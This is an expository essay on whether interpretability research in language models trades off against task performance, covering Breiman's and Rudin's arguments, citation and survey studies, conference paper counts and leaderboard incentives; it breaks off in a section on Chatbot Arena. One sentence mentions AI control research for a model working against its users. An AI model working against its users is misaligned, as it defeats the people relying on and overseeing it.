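# Task performance and interpretability in language model research: incentives, publication practice and the question of neglect

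## Three claims about performance and interpretability

Language models are the programs behind chatbots, coding assistants and most other AI systems that read and write text. Most research on them aims at *task performance*, or how well a model does on tests. A smaller body of research aims at *interpretability*, the degree to which people can understand why a model produces its outputs (the word also names the research itself). People who think the balance is wrong give different reasons. Some hold that a model people can understand must be a worse model. Others point to careers and revenue, which depend on performance, and others think the field has its priorities wrong. People often make these claims together, as if each supported the next, but the claims need different evidence, and a person could accept any one and reject the rest.

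### Training and scoring a language model

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its *weights*, a very long list of numbers that start out random. During training, a program feeds the model text, checks what probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. For large models this goes on across trillions of tokens. The quantity that falls as the predictions improve is the *loss*. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the usual version, for a text of N tokens, as

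loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to token xᵢ after seeing all the tokens before it. A correct token to which the model gave a probability of one half contributes about 0.69 to the total before averaging. One to which it gave a probability of one in a hundred contributes about 4.6.

Few users want a model only to predict text, so developers also score models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. A benchmark might contain a thousand arithmetic word problems, with one point for each final number that matches the answer key. Loss and benchmark scores both depend only on outputs, so two models could earn the same score by quite different methods.

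Such a model can be hard to understand even though its developers have every weight on file. The network does only arithmetic, and developers can also inspect the intermediate numbers it computes, called *activations*. But no person chose these numbers or labeled what they represent. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) compares the situation to a pseudo-random number generator, whose next number could in principle be predicted from its code, though in practice nobody can do it. With the weights, a researcher can reproduce any output exactly and still not know which part of the input mattered, or what the model would do with a slightly different input.

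### Kinds of interpretability

A *post-hoc explanation* is produced after training, for a model that was trained without regard to explaining it. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which researchers adapted the language model BERT to detect fake news, then applied LIME, a method that varies the input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. LIME gives each word a weight for how far it pushed the prediction towards "fake". The weights are easy to read, but they often don't add up to the model's actual output.

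The deeper worry about such explanations is *faithfulness*, whether they report what caused the output. Rudin (2018) gives an example from criminal justice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, but not race. Because both factors correlate with race in the data, a second model could use race to imitate the predictions quite well, and so "explain" them by something the original model never used.

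An *inherently interpretable model* avoids this problem because its design or training forces at least part of its computation into a form people can read. Rudin gives the example of a list of three rules that the CORELS algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. These rules are the whole model, so readers don't need a separate explanation of it, which could be wrong.

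*Mechanistic interpretability* explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers usually apply it to finished models, so it overlaps with post-hoc work, but it aims to find the parts of the model that produce the behaviour. Palikhe and colleagues list ROME under this heading. Given a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model predicts "Seattle". The researchers scramble the activations for "Space Needle" until the model no longer predicts "Seattle", then restore the original activations one place at a time. If restoring them at one place brings "Seattle" back, the model was probably carrying the fact there.

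There is no common scale for measuring these kinds of interpretability. Rudin doubts that there can be an all-purpose definition of interpretability, and Gambhir and colleagues call their own ranking of models subjective. This matters for any claim that a given gain in interpretability lowers performance by a certain amount, because interpretability has no agreed unit.

### What would count as evidence

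The *trade-off claim* is that a more interpretable model will perform worse when the task, the data and the *training compute* (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training) are held fixed. Researchers can test it by training two models that differ only in whether they are constrained to be interpretable, then comparing their loss and benchmark scores. A weak form of the claim is almost true by definition. If interpretable models are a subset of all the models one could have trained, the best of them cannot fit the data better than the best model overall. The important question is then how large the gap is, and it may be zero.

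The *incentive claim* is that researchers and the people who pay them pursue performance because they are rewarded for it. For this to be true, better performance must actually bring more acceptances, citations, jobs or sales, and people must choose their projects for those rewards rather than out of curiosity or conviction. The incentive claim can hold where the trade-off claim fails. For example, the three-rule list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score with more than 130 factors that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Yet Rudin sees no clear way to make money from three rules that anyone can copy.

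The *neglect claim* is that interpretability gets less effort than it deserves. Counting alone cannot settle it. Suppose one paper in ten were about interpretability. Whether that is too few depends on what one compares it with:

- Against the *share of papers* on other topics, a tenth might look generous.
- By *money* the picture could reverse, since training a large model costs far more than writing most papers.
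- Someone who thinks poorly understood models could do great harm will measure effort against that *risk*, and then has to ask whether more research would actually reduce it. If the methods do not work, a small budget may be the right one.
- Measured against the *speed of capability progress*, even a growing field can fall behind, because the models may change faster than anyone learns to understand them.

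A person who says "neglected" without choosing among these has not yet said anything that evidence could refute.

The three claims affect one another. The less performance a model loses by being interpretable, the harder it is to justify neglecting interpretability or giving it only modest effort. Belief in the trade-off can also reinforce itself. Rudin thinks it has led many researchers not to attempt an interpretable model, and researchers who don't try won't find one that performs as well.

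### Breiman's dilemma

The classic statement of the trade-off claim is in "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (Breiman, 2001), although Breiman's complaint was that his fellow statisticians cared too little about prediction. He divided them into two cultures. The first, which he put at 98 per cent of statisticians, assumed a simple equation for how nature produced the data and drew conclusions from its coefficients. The second treated that process as unknown and judged a model by its accuracy on data held back for testing.

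As evidence, Breiman compared decision trees with random forests. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions that ends in a prediction. When he showed an assembly of Colorado judges a tree explaining delays in criminal trials, they understood it well enough to recognise which district was slow. A random forest combines the votes of perhaps a hundred trees, each built with some randomness. The forest made fewer errors than the tree on all ten datasets he tested. Its error rate was 3.4 per cent against the tree's 12.4 for recognising letters, 2.9 against 5.9 for breast cancer, and 24.2 against 25.3 for diabetes. Breiman graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma, and his advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". Language model developers have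 largely worked in that order.

### The DARPA chart and Rudin's reply

When DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, was preparing a programme on explainable AI, Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed prospective contractors a chart of prediction accuracy against explainability. The chart placed deep learning at the accurate but hard-to-explain end and decision trees at the explainable but less accurate end. It was labelled "notional". Gunning and Aha later wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* of a seemingly "inherent tension" between the two qualities. The programme aimed to reduce this tension by teaching deep networks more explainable features, improving models that were already interpretable, or inferring an interpretable approximation of any black-box model. In this case, belief in a trade-off led to interpretability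 funding for eleven development teams.

Rudin argued against the belief and criticised the same chart, which was not based on data and had no units on its axes. She also thought it unfair to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that readable models are less accurate. Her main claim was limited to structured data, meaning tables whose columns already stand for something, such as age or number of prior arrests. She argued that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on such data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm.

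The evidence for this is good, if uneven. COMPAS is a weak test case because, by Rudin's own account, experts designed it by hand, and it might count as interpretable if its owner published it. A 2018 credit-scoring competition is stronger evidence, because the organisers had asked for black boxes with explanations attached and interpretable models did just as well. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues also found strong evidence against the trade-off. The 2026 study itself compared sixteen interpretable methods with each other on 216 datasets, but did not compare them with black boxes, so it cannot measure the performance gap between the two. It did find that methods that search for the sparsest model take significantly longer to train.

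### The argument from many good models

Why should a readable model be just as accurate? Rudin's answer starts from another of Breiman's observations. Choose five predictors out of thirty and there are about 140,000 possible equations, many of them within 1 per cent of the best and each telling a different story about which variables matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Rashomon set* is now the name for all the models that come close to the best one. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) has the definition in compact form:

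R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Here F is the family of models being considered, L is the expected loss, f* is the best model in the family, and θ is the extra loss one will tolerate.

Breiman took the Rashomon effect as a warning against trusting any single equation. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses it to argue against his Occam dilemma. When outcomes are noisy, complex models fit accidents of the training data and do badly on new cases. The analyst then has to use simpler families of models, in which a larger fraction perform about equally well. If the Rashomon set is large enough, it contains neighbourhoods of similar functions. Because simple functions can approximate complicated ones, such a neighbourhood will usually include a simple model, which is accurate because every model in the set is.

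The argument shows that a good simple model probably exists, but not how to find it. CORELS minimises the error rate plus λ times the number of rules, so with λ at 0.01 an extra rule must cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Problems of this type are computationally hard in general, though CORELS solved the Broward County case in under a minute.

### Why language models are a different case

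Rudin says the argument applies only to noisy problems. She classes computer vision and language as non-noisy, because a picture of a chair always contains a chair. She writes that very complex networks dominate in those fields and that the Rashomon effect may be weaker there. Breiman's table loosely fits this reading. The random forest gained nine percentage points on the letters dataset, where the right answer is seldom in doubt, and about one on the diabetes dataset.

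Predicting the next token is noisy, since "She ordered a" has many sensible continuations. Noise favours simple models when data are limited, because complex models then generalise badly, but language models are trained on a great deal of data. The largest training set in Breiman's table has 43,500 cases, whereas Madsen and colleagues trained a model with eight billion weights on more than a trillion tokens. At that scale, noise probably favours simple models much less.

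The step from complex functions to simple ones is also doubtful for language models. Rudin uses "simple model" to mean one that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, and such a model works because the columns of the table already mean something. A token, however, means little apart from its context, so the network has to build its own useful features. Gambhir and colleagues similarly argue that language calls for such flexible models because its structure is unknown and highly complex. Countless networks may well have nearly the same loss, and all of them may be unreadable. Slow training is also a bigger problem for a language model than for a model of a small table. Language models reach lower loss through more compute, so when compute is fixed, using any of it for interpretability reduces performance.

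This does not prove the trade-off claim for language models, but it removes one general reason to think the claim false. Rudin and others had already argued against the trade-off beyond tabular data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites a series of image-recognition networks that became considerably more interpretable without losing accuracy. These networks make only part of their computation readable. Madsen and colleagues attempt the same for language, and experiments are needed to determine how this more modest goal affects performance.

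## How much interpretability research is published, and who uses it

Two studies have tried to measure how much interpretability research is published and whether other researchers use it. Both questions bear on the claim that researchers neglect interpretability. A 2024 study covers language processing conferences and tracks who cites interpretability papers and for what purpose. A 2026 study counts interpretability papers at the leading machine learning conferences, but only those with some connection to AI safety.

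### How the citation study worked

Critics of interpretability often complain that it seldom tells anyone how to build a better model, and so has little effect on the rest of the field. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) tests this complaint for what conferences on natural language processing (NLP) call *interpretability and analysis* (IA) research. This category includes any paper whose main aim is a deeper understanding of models or methods, such as one that traces a fact through a network's activations or one that maps the kinds of question on which models fail.

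Mosbach and colleagues began with the papers that ACL and EMNLP, the two main NLP conferences, accepted from 2018 to 2023. From Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, they collected everything those papers cite and everything that cites them. This gave them a graph of 185,384 papers with 786,376 citations between them. Each ACL or EMNLP paper belongs to a track, such as machine translation or dialogue, and interpretability and analysis (IA) has had a track since 2020. The other papers in the graph had no track label, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict a paper's track from its title and abstract.

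The classifier makes a lot of mistakes, partly because many papers would fit two or three tracks. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a more informative check, on 556 papers that two of the researchers had read, every paper the classifier labelled IA was IA, but it found only 42 per cent of the IA papers. Mosbach and colleagues regard this as a safe kind of error because it understates the amount of IA research.

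The error has the opposite effect on their estimate of how many citations to IA papers come from outside IA, because every citing IA paper that the classifier misses is counted as an outside paper. Their answer is reliable only because they repeated the count on just the ACL and EMNLP papers, whose true tracks they knew. Of the 2,283 citations to IA papers in that smaller graph, 846 (37 per cent) come from other IA papers, so nearly two thirds come from outside.

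Half of the study was an analysis of citations. Between March and June 2024, 138 people answered a survey on how they use IA research and what they think of it. About 61 per cent of them did not work on IA. Two of the researchers also coded papers by hand, reading each paper's title and abstract and noting its themes.

### Citations from the rest of the field

IA grew faster than any other track that existed throughout the period, from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023. Part of this growth may come from relabelling. The conferences kept changing their tracks, so to get a consistent series, Mosbach and colleagues counted a new EMNLP track called "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models" as IA. Some of that track's papers on language modelling may have had little to do with interpretability. Still, IA was the sixth largest of 27 tracks, with 477 papers.

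To find out whether other researchers read these papers, one could compare average citation counts, but a few famous papers collect most of the citations in any field and distort the average. Mosbach and colleagues used the *Citation Success Index* (CSI) instead. It is the probability that a random paper from group A has more citations than a random paper from group B:

CSI(A, B) = (pairs in which the paper from A has more citations) / (all pairs of one paper from A and one from B)

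Suppose three IA papers have 3, 8 and 20 citations, and three machine translation papers from the same year have 1, 5 and 300. Pairing each IA paper with each translation paper gives nine pairs. The IA paper with 3 citations has the higher count in one of its pairs, and the other two IA papers do in two each, so the index is 5/9, or about 56 per cent. The translation papers have almost ten times as many citations in total, but nearly all of those are to a single paper.

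A randomly chosen IA paper from 2023 had a 57.1 per cent chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper. This is a modest advantage, since the chance would be about 50 per cent if the two groups were equally cited. Only two tracks, ethics and large language models, did better than IA that year.

The study also measured *betweenness centrality*, which is how often a paper lies on the shortest chain of citations between two other papers. IA had the second-highest median of all tracks, behind large language models, and some tracks had a median of zero. This shows that IA researchers are not just citing one another, but it doesn't show much more, because a paper can connect two parts of a field simply by being cited in the introductions of papers in both.

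How often other researchers cite interpretability and analysis (IA) research depends on their topic. Among ACL and EMNLP papers with known tracks, 11.2 per cent of the references in papers on large language models were to IA research, compared with 1.3 per cent in papers on sentiment analysis, which classifies text by the opinion it expresses.

### What other researchers take from it

Researchers may cite a paper because it changed their method, or only to mention its topic. Semantic Scholar's software guesses the purpose of each citation and marks some as highly influential. By its labels, researchers cite the best-known IA papers mostly as background, whereas they cite the best-known papers on other subjects mostly because they use the papers' methods. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because the most cited papers outside IA include resources that people cite because they have used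 them, such as HotpotQA, a set of questions for testing models, and BART, a language model.

Mosbach and colleagues then used Semantic Scholar's labels to find papers outside IA that were strongly influenced by one of the ten most cited IA papers. They found 456, more than a third of which proposed new methods. For example, many new techniques for getting language models to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt cite an analysis of what the examples contribute. Many techniques for reducing bias cite datasets that measure stereotypes in language models.

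The IA category is broad enough to include the stereotype datasets, which are close to benchmarks and do not explain what happens inside a model. Evaluation was a main contribution of about a third of the fifty most cited IA papers. The papers that survey respondents named as influences on their own work focused much more on the insides of models. About a third analysed internal representations, and about a quarter used *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a chosen property from a model's activations. The influence shown in the citation graph may therefore not all come from interpretability in the narrower sense of studying the insides of models.

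Mosbach and colleagues also found that 22 of the fifty most cited papers outside IA were highly influenced by at least one IA paper. They concluded that IA findings are acknowledged in the field's most influential work but probably don't drive it.

The result for the top fifty papers is more informative than the result for the 456. The top fifty were chosen without regard to IA research, and it seems to have had little influence on more than half of them. The 456 were included because IA research had influenced them, so they show that interpretability sometimes leads to new methods but not how often it does.

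Even so, 28 out of 50 is hard to interpret without a comparison. If, say, 35 of the same 50 papers owed nothing to research on machine translation, or on dialogue, interpretability would be one of the more influential subjects. The labels also miss uncited influence. In the survey, 65 per cent of the people outside IA said that IA research had changed their picture of what models can and cannot do, and such a change may lead a researcher to choose a different project without citing the reason.

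### What the survey found

Of the 138 respondents, 133 called IA research important. Their most common reason, which 90 per cent of them gave, was that it helps people understand the abilities and limits of models. Half thought it helps improve those abilities. Only nine respondents said it had no effect on their own work, and 60 per cent of those working outside IA said it gave them research ideas.

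These figures are probably biased in favour of interpretability research. Mosbach and colleagues advertised the survey through their own networks, social media and public mailing lists, and people who care about interpretability are more likely to spend twelve minutes answering questions about it. PhD students made up 41 per cent of the respondents. Five respondents were full professors, and only one applied NLP in industry without being a researcher, so the survey provides little evidence about what companies find useful.

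Respondents were less positive when asked more specific questions. Most agreed that NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without IA findings, but not that progress would have been impossible. They valued IA most for work on bias (72 per cent called it very important) and on reasoning and factual accuracy (63 per cent). They valued it least for engineering large language models, where 31 per cent thought it had no importance.

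That last figure is weaker support for the critics than it first appears. Engineering is how developers get large models to perform well, but this kind of engineering was described in an earlier survey question as distributed training and inference on different hardware, along with training dynamics and instability. Much of that is about keeping thousands of chips busy, and a study of what a model's activations represent would be unlikely to help with it. Even so, more than two thirds of the respondents saw interpretability research as having some importance for this engineering.

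Surprisingly, respondents who worked on IA rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did. So did those who read more IA papers than papers on other topics, and those who often used its concepts. If people were simply promoting their own subject, one would expect these groups to rate it higher.

Mosbach and colleagues suggest two explanations. Insiders may know the research better and so judge it more accurately. Or the two groups may be judging different samples, since specialists read the average IA paper while outsiders hear only about the best ones. If so, both groups could be right, because the average paper might have little effect while a few have a great deal. It is not obvious whether a field's usefulness should be judged by its average paper or its best ones, and most fields would look worse by the first measure.

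Some respondents refused to judge the research by its usefulness. One wrote, "Without it, we're not doing science," and another, "It's cool! That's enough for me." A third blamed "extrinsic sociological factors in the broader field of AI" for the way people define utility. For these respondents, a finding about how a model works is worth having even if it never raises a benchmark score. If they are right, a study that counts new methods and citations will undervalue interpretability, however accurate the counts are. Mosbach and colleagues have some sympathy with this view, and call the focus on performance a feature of NLP at this point in time, which might change.

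### Eight years of machine learning papers

The citation study stops at 2023 and leaves out machine learning conferences, where a growing number of interpretability papers appear. The count from 2026 covers all 55,794 papers that the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, have accepted since 2019, excluding NeurIPS 2026.

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to put it in one of four classes. These were AI safety (research on the risks of advanced AI systems and of systems that pursue the wrong goals); truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. Each paper in the safety class then went into one of 17 subjects, including interpretability.

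The safety class contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent of the total. Its share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, especially quickly between 2023 and 2024. The number of papers grew even more, from nine in 2019 to 999 in 2026, although the 2026 figure covers only two of the three conferences.

Interpretability was the largest of the 17 subjects, with 657 papers, or 28 per cent of the safety papers and about 1.2 per cent of all papers. Alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, was second with 457. Adversarial robustness, the ability of models to resist inputs designed to fool them, was the largest subject until interpretability overtook it in 2023.

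Judging by conference papers, interpretability is arguably the least neglected subject in AI safety. AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its users, had nine papers in eight years. Anyone who wants more interpretability research for the sake of safety has to explain why it should come before subjects like AI control.

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers in the count were linked to an organisation, training programme or funder on a list of those active in safety research, which included the large AI companies. In 2026, 150 of 954 were. The search missed perhaps a tenth of such links, far too few to change the conclusion that most of the growth has come from researchers with no visible tie to the groups that promote safety research. Many academics apparently now find safety papers worth writing, which is evidence against a strong form of the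 incentive claim, that they would avoid such topics unless someone made a special effort to pay them.

### How the share depends on the definition

The figure of 1.2 per cent is lower than it would be under most definitions of interpretability. The count put explainable AI in a different class, so the 657 papers would probably not include one that improved on a post-hoc method such as LIME. They would probably also exclude a paper on how networks learn, unless its abstract connected the topic with safety. The people who made the count accept that the boundary between safety and neighbouring fields is fuzzy. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks trends in AI research, had the same difficulty, as it found no authoritative definition of AI safety research and had to write its own before counting.

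The conferences' own summaries give only totals, without the breakdown by subject that would be a useful check. ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 submissions and 5,355 accepted papers in its retrospective on the year's reviewing, and NeurIPS (2025) reported 21,575 submissions and 5,290 accepted papers.

ICLR asks authors to choose a primary area for each submission, and these public choices are an indirect indication of what the papers are about. In *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a forum user called root tallied the choices for 19,658 submissions. Explainable AI came ninth, with 689 submissions (3.5 per cent), and foundation models came first, with 20 per cent. Of the papers ICLR accepted in 2025 and 2026, 355 (3.9 per cent) were labelled "interpretability and explainable AI".

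| Papers counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related interpretability, accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | 657 of 55,794 | 1.2% |
| Explainable AI, submitted to ICLR 2026 | 689 of 19,658 | 3.5% |
| Interpretability and explainable AI, accepted at ICLR 2025 and 2026 | 355 of 9,054 | 3.9% |
| Interpretability and analysis, ACL and EMNLP papers in the track list of Mosbach and colleagues | 477 of 6,994 | 6.8% |

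The highest share in the table is more than five times the lowest. Different definitions explain much of the gap, but not all of it. The first row averages over eight years, most of which had far less safety research than there is now, whereas the ICLR rows cover only the last two years. The last row covers only language conferences. The difference between the first and last rows is therefore not good evidence that machine learning researchers care less about interpretability than NLP researchers do.

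Interpretability's share of papers at ICLR does not seem to fall between submission and acceptance, as would be expected if reviewers were prejudiced against it. This is weak evidence because the two figures cover different years, and it does not account for papers that researchers never wrote because they expected a rejection.

Counting by official area has its own weakness, because each paper gets only one area and the count will miss interpretability papers filed under another. The list of ICML 2026 papers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, includes *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, a paper about the form in which a network stores facts. Mosbach and colleagues would surely have counted it as IA, but its official area is large language models. NeurIPS authors may not even find a suitable heading, because the conference's *Call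 For Papers 2026* (2026) lists 21 topics and none of them is interpretability, although the organisers do encourage in-depth analysis of existing methods.

Authors can invent as many keywords as they like, so one topic can be split among several. The eight most frequent keywords in Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* include "benchmark" but no term for interpretability. But the same list counts "LLM", "LLMs" and "Large Language Models" separately. Interpretability can easily drop out of such a ranking when some authors call it "interpretability", others "explainability" and others "mechanistic interpretability".

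### What paper counts can show about neglect

These figures all count against the idea that researchers ignore interpretability. In root's tally, it is more than three quarters the size of optimization, the study of how to train models efficiently, which few people would call neglected. It was the fastest-growing track at the NLP conferences, and other researchers cite it at least as much as most topics. An argument that interpretability is neglected therefore needs to rest on something other than a shortage of people working on it.

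It is much harder to estimate interpretability's share of research effort than its share of papers, partly because some papers take far more resources than others. Companies also do a great deal of capabilities research that they never publish, so interpretability's share of published work is probably higher than its share of all work. But the count of accepted papers leaves out workshops and blogs, and some of the best-known interpretability research appears only on blogs. One workshop on mechanistic interpretability received 801 submissions in 2026, more than all the interpretability papers that the 2026 count found at the main conferences in eight years, though many of the submissions would not have passed review at a main conference. These omissions skew the estimate in different directions, and nobody knows how large any of them is.

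Growth in the number of papers has also become a poorer sign of growth in effort. ICLR received 11,603 submissions in 2025 and 19,525 a year later (ICLR, 2026), but researchers are unlikely to have done two thirds more work in that time. AI tools have made papers much easier to produce. ICLR's organisers found many submissions that cited nonexistent papers, and rejected those in which people had confirmed the error. At the mechanistic interpretability workshop, the share of submissions with a single author rose from about 9 per cent in 2024 to 24 per cent in 2026. A topic's share of all papers is a slightly more reliable measure than its number of papers, because the increase affects every topic, but quick papers are surely easier to write on some topics than on others.

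One survey respondent raised the most serious difficulty, objecting that the questions were about whether IA research is useful rather than whether it is *more* useful than the other things researchers could do with limited time and money. Mosbach and colleagues replied that the citation analysis does compare IA with other subjects, and that the best use of effort is subjective. The first point is true of citations, but the neglect claim is about where the next researcher should work, and a topic can have more citations than another and still be the worse choice.

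When Mosbach and colleagues asked survey respondents what was missing from IA research, a quarter of the answers mentioned a unified understanding or a view of the big picture. The next most common complaints were that findings were of little practical use, did not improve models and gave no guidance on what to do. A tenth of the answers mentioned the lack of agreed, trustworthy methods, without which it is hard to tell a good result from a bad one. If these respondents are right, publishing twice as many papers of the same kind would do little good.

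## Leaderboards and peer review: how academic research came to reward scores

Interpretability papers are fairly common and other researchers cite them, but an academic may still gain more by raising a score than by explaining a model. The usual explanation starts with benchmarks. When everyone uses the same test, researchers can compare very different methods, and anyone can quickly see whether a new score beats the old one. Reviewers who are short of time then use the score as a shortcut to judge the paper, and authors who expect this choose projects likely to yield a higher score. There is good evidence that benchmarks make methods comparable and results quick to check. The effects on reviewers and authors are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly testimony.

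### Why American funders turned to shared tests

In 1966, John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive, chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reported to the US National Academy of Sciences on machine translation (*Why HLT Works*, 2015). According to *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996), the committee's report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and made an interest in the subject almost shameful. Three years later, Pierce also attacked speech recognition, complaining that researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and that nobody gained any clear knowledge from the work.

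Funding returned in 1986 through Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA. In his approach, now called the *common-task method*, several teams worked on the same problem with the same data, and a neutral government agency scored their systems by a measure fixed in advance. For speech recognition the measure was the word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number the speaker said. If a speaker said ten words and the system misheard one and dropped another, its error rate was 20 per cent. Church and Hestness write in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (2019) that no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time.

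Some researchers disliked it and compared it to being back in first grade. But it let funders see progress and made it hard to win money with a glamorous demonstration. Teams that had objected to two official tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour and keeping only the changes that helped. Some groups took part without any funding because they valued the shared data and the company of other teams.

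Reviewing became fairer in at least one respect. Church and Hestness recall that reviewers in computational linguistics used to give high grades to papers from their own school of thought and low grades to those from rival schools. In information retrieval, which had used shared tests since the 1960s, reviewers gave good grades to papers with good numbers, whichever school they came from. Numbers also exposed exaggerated claims. When Church was preparing a paper on part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on) in the late 1980s, colleagues told him that the field had already solved that problem and the rest of syntax. Researchers had kept promising funders more in each proposal and then declaring success. Church's method could stand up to a credible test, and the audience welcomed it.

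Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, think that shared benchmarks have also been good for neural networks. They report that colleagues suggested the field was slow to appreciate the networks because it had no way to check whether they were a good idea. Yann LeCun, who kept working on neural networks while they were out of fashion, complained that other researchers knew the networks worked but gave up on them because nobody understood why. If LeCun is right, a demand for understanding delayed the technology that today's language models depend on, and benchmark results helped bring it back into use.

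Few computational linguistics papers had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but nearly all did a decade later. Church helped bring about this change and came to think it had gone too far. He and Hestness warn that the literature is turning into "a giant leaderboard", and that reviewers grade papers more on numbers and the quality of the English than on insight. The complaint is more credible because Church championed evaluation than it would be from someone whose own methods had lost out, though it is still an impression rather than a measurement.

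### GLUE, SuperGLUE and the supply of benchmarks

A benchmark can reward improvement only while its scores have room to rise. GLUE, released in 2018, combined nine English-language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and ranked models by their average score. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) credits benchmarks like GLUE with helping to drive real advances. But by the summer of 2019 the best models had passed GLUE's estimate of human performance, and its creators had already released SuperGLUE, a harder set of tasks. Models passed the human estimate on SuperGLUE in early 2021.

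Scores near the top of a benchmark also mean less, because some of the answers still marked wrong are reasonable. In an example from Church and Hestness, a photograph shows a person in a green baseball cap, and a system might label part of it "baseball cap", "cap", "green hat", "hat" or "head". The answer key has one label, so the other four count as wrong. A researcher who gains the last few points on such a test may only have matched the labelling habits of the people who wrote the key.

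This cycle of release, saturation and replacement sustains the supply of publishable improvements, because a new benchmark starts with low scores and many groups can each report a new best result for a year or two. Some replacements instead begin when researchers learn how models fail and turn that finding into a benchmark others can compete on. Researchers made SQuAD 2.0, a test of answering questions about a passage of text, after noticing that existing systems could not reliably decline to answer when the passage did not contain the answer.

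### What a ranking leaves out

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky use economics to describe the gap between what leaderboards reward and what people want from a model. They treat a leaderboard as a consumer whose *utility*, the benefit it gets from a good, depends only on a model's rank. A gain in accuracy raises this utility only if it moves the model up the ranking, so a graph of utility against accuracy looks like a staircase. Practitioners, the people who use the models, benefit from any gain in accuracy, and also from models being small, fast and fair.

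In an example from Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, a very simple model scores 78 per cent on a task, a small neural network scores 81 and a large one scores 92. Some practitioners would be happy with a lightweight model that scores 85 per cent, but it would not top the leaderboard. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite the leaderboard for SNLI, a benchmark of sentence pairs, where most of the submitted models are large and score above 85 per cent.

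They discuss three gaps between rankings and practitioners' needs: the staircase, the cost of running a model, and robustness, under which they include fairness. Interpretability is not among them, but they say the list is incomplete, and the same reasoning applies. Suppose the best published score on a benchmark is 89.9. Model A scores 90.2, and nobody can follow how it reaches its answers. Model B scores 90.0, and its users can trace each answer to the parts of the input that produced it. A takes first place and B second, and B would still be second if it were perfectly transparent. Now suppose a hospital rates how easy each model is to understand from 0 to 10, gives A a 2 and B a 6, and values a model as

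value = score + w × ease of understanding

where w is the number of benchmark points the hospital would give up for one more step on its scale. B is the better choice whenever 4w is more than 0.2, so whenever w is above 0.05. If w is 0.1, A is worth 90.4 to the hospital and B is worth 90.6.

The lead of 0.2 points may be due to chance. On a test with 1,000 questions, it amounts to two questions, which is too few to show that A is more accurate. Church and Hestness observe that leaderboards rarely report error bars, so a reader would probably not notice the problem.

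Leaderboards are only one incentive among several, and researchers sometimes build things that leaderboards don't reward. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, is 40 per cent smaller and 60 per cent faster, and keeps 97 per cent of BERT's language understanding. Its developers had a reason to make it because cheaper models save users money. Whether buyers want interpretability enough to create a similar incentive is a question about the AI industry.

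Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose that leaderboards require developers to report statistics such as model size, speed and energy use, so that users can weight them and produce their own rankings. This would be easy for size, which everyone measures in the same way, but much harder for interpretability, which has no agreed unit. Once researchers had built StereoSet, a measure of social bias, it got a leaderboard that ranks language models by how unbiased they are.

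### Chatbot Arena and the trouble with checking a rank

An answer key is of little use for judging chatbots that write essays and give advice. Chatbot Arena instead ranks models using many votes from users. Anyone can enter a prompt, compare anonymous answers from two different models, and vote for the better one. Developers can advertise a model's place near the top, and readers can check it in seconds.

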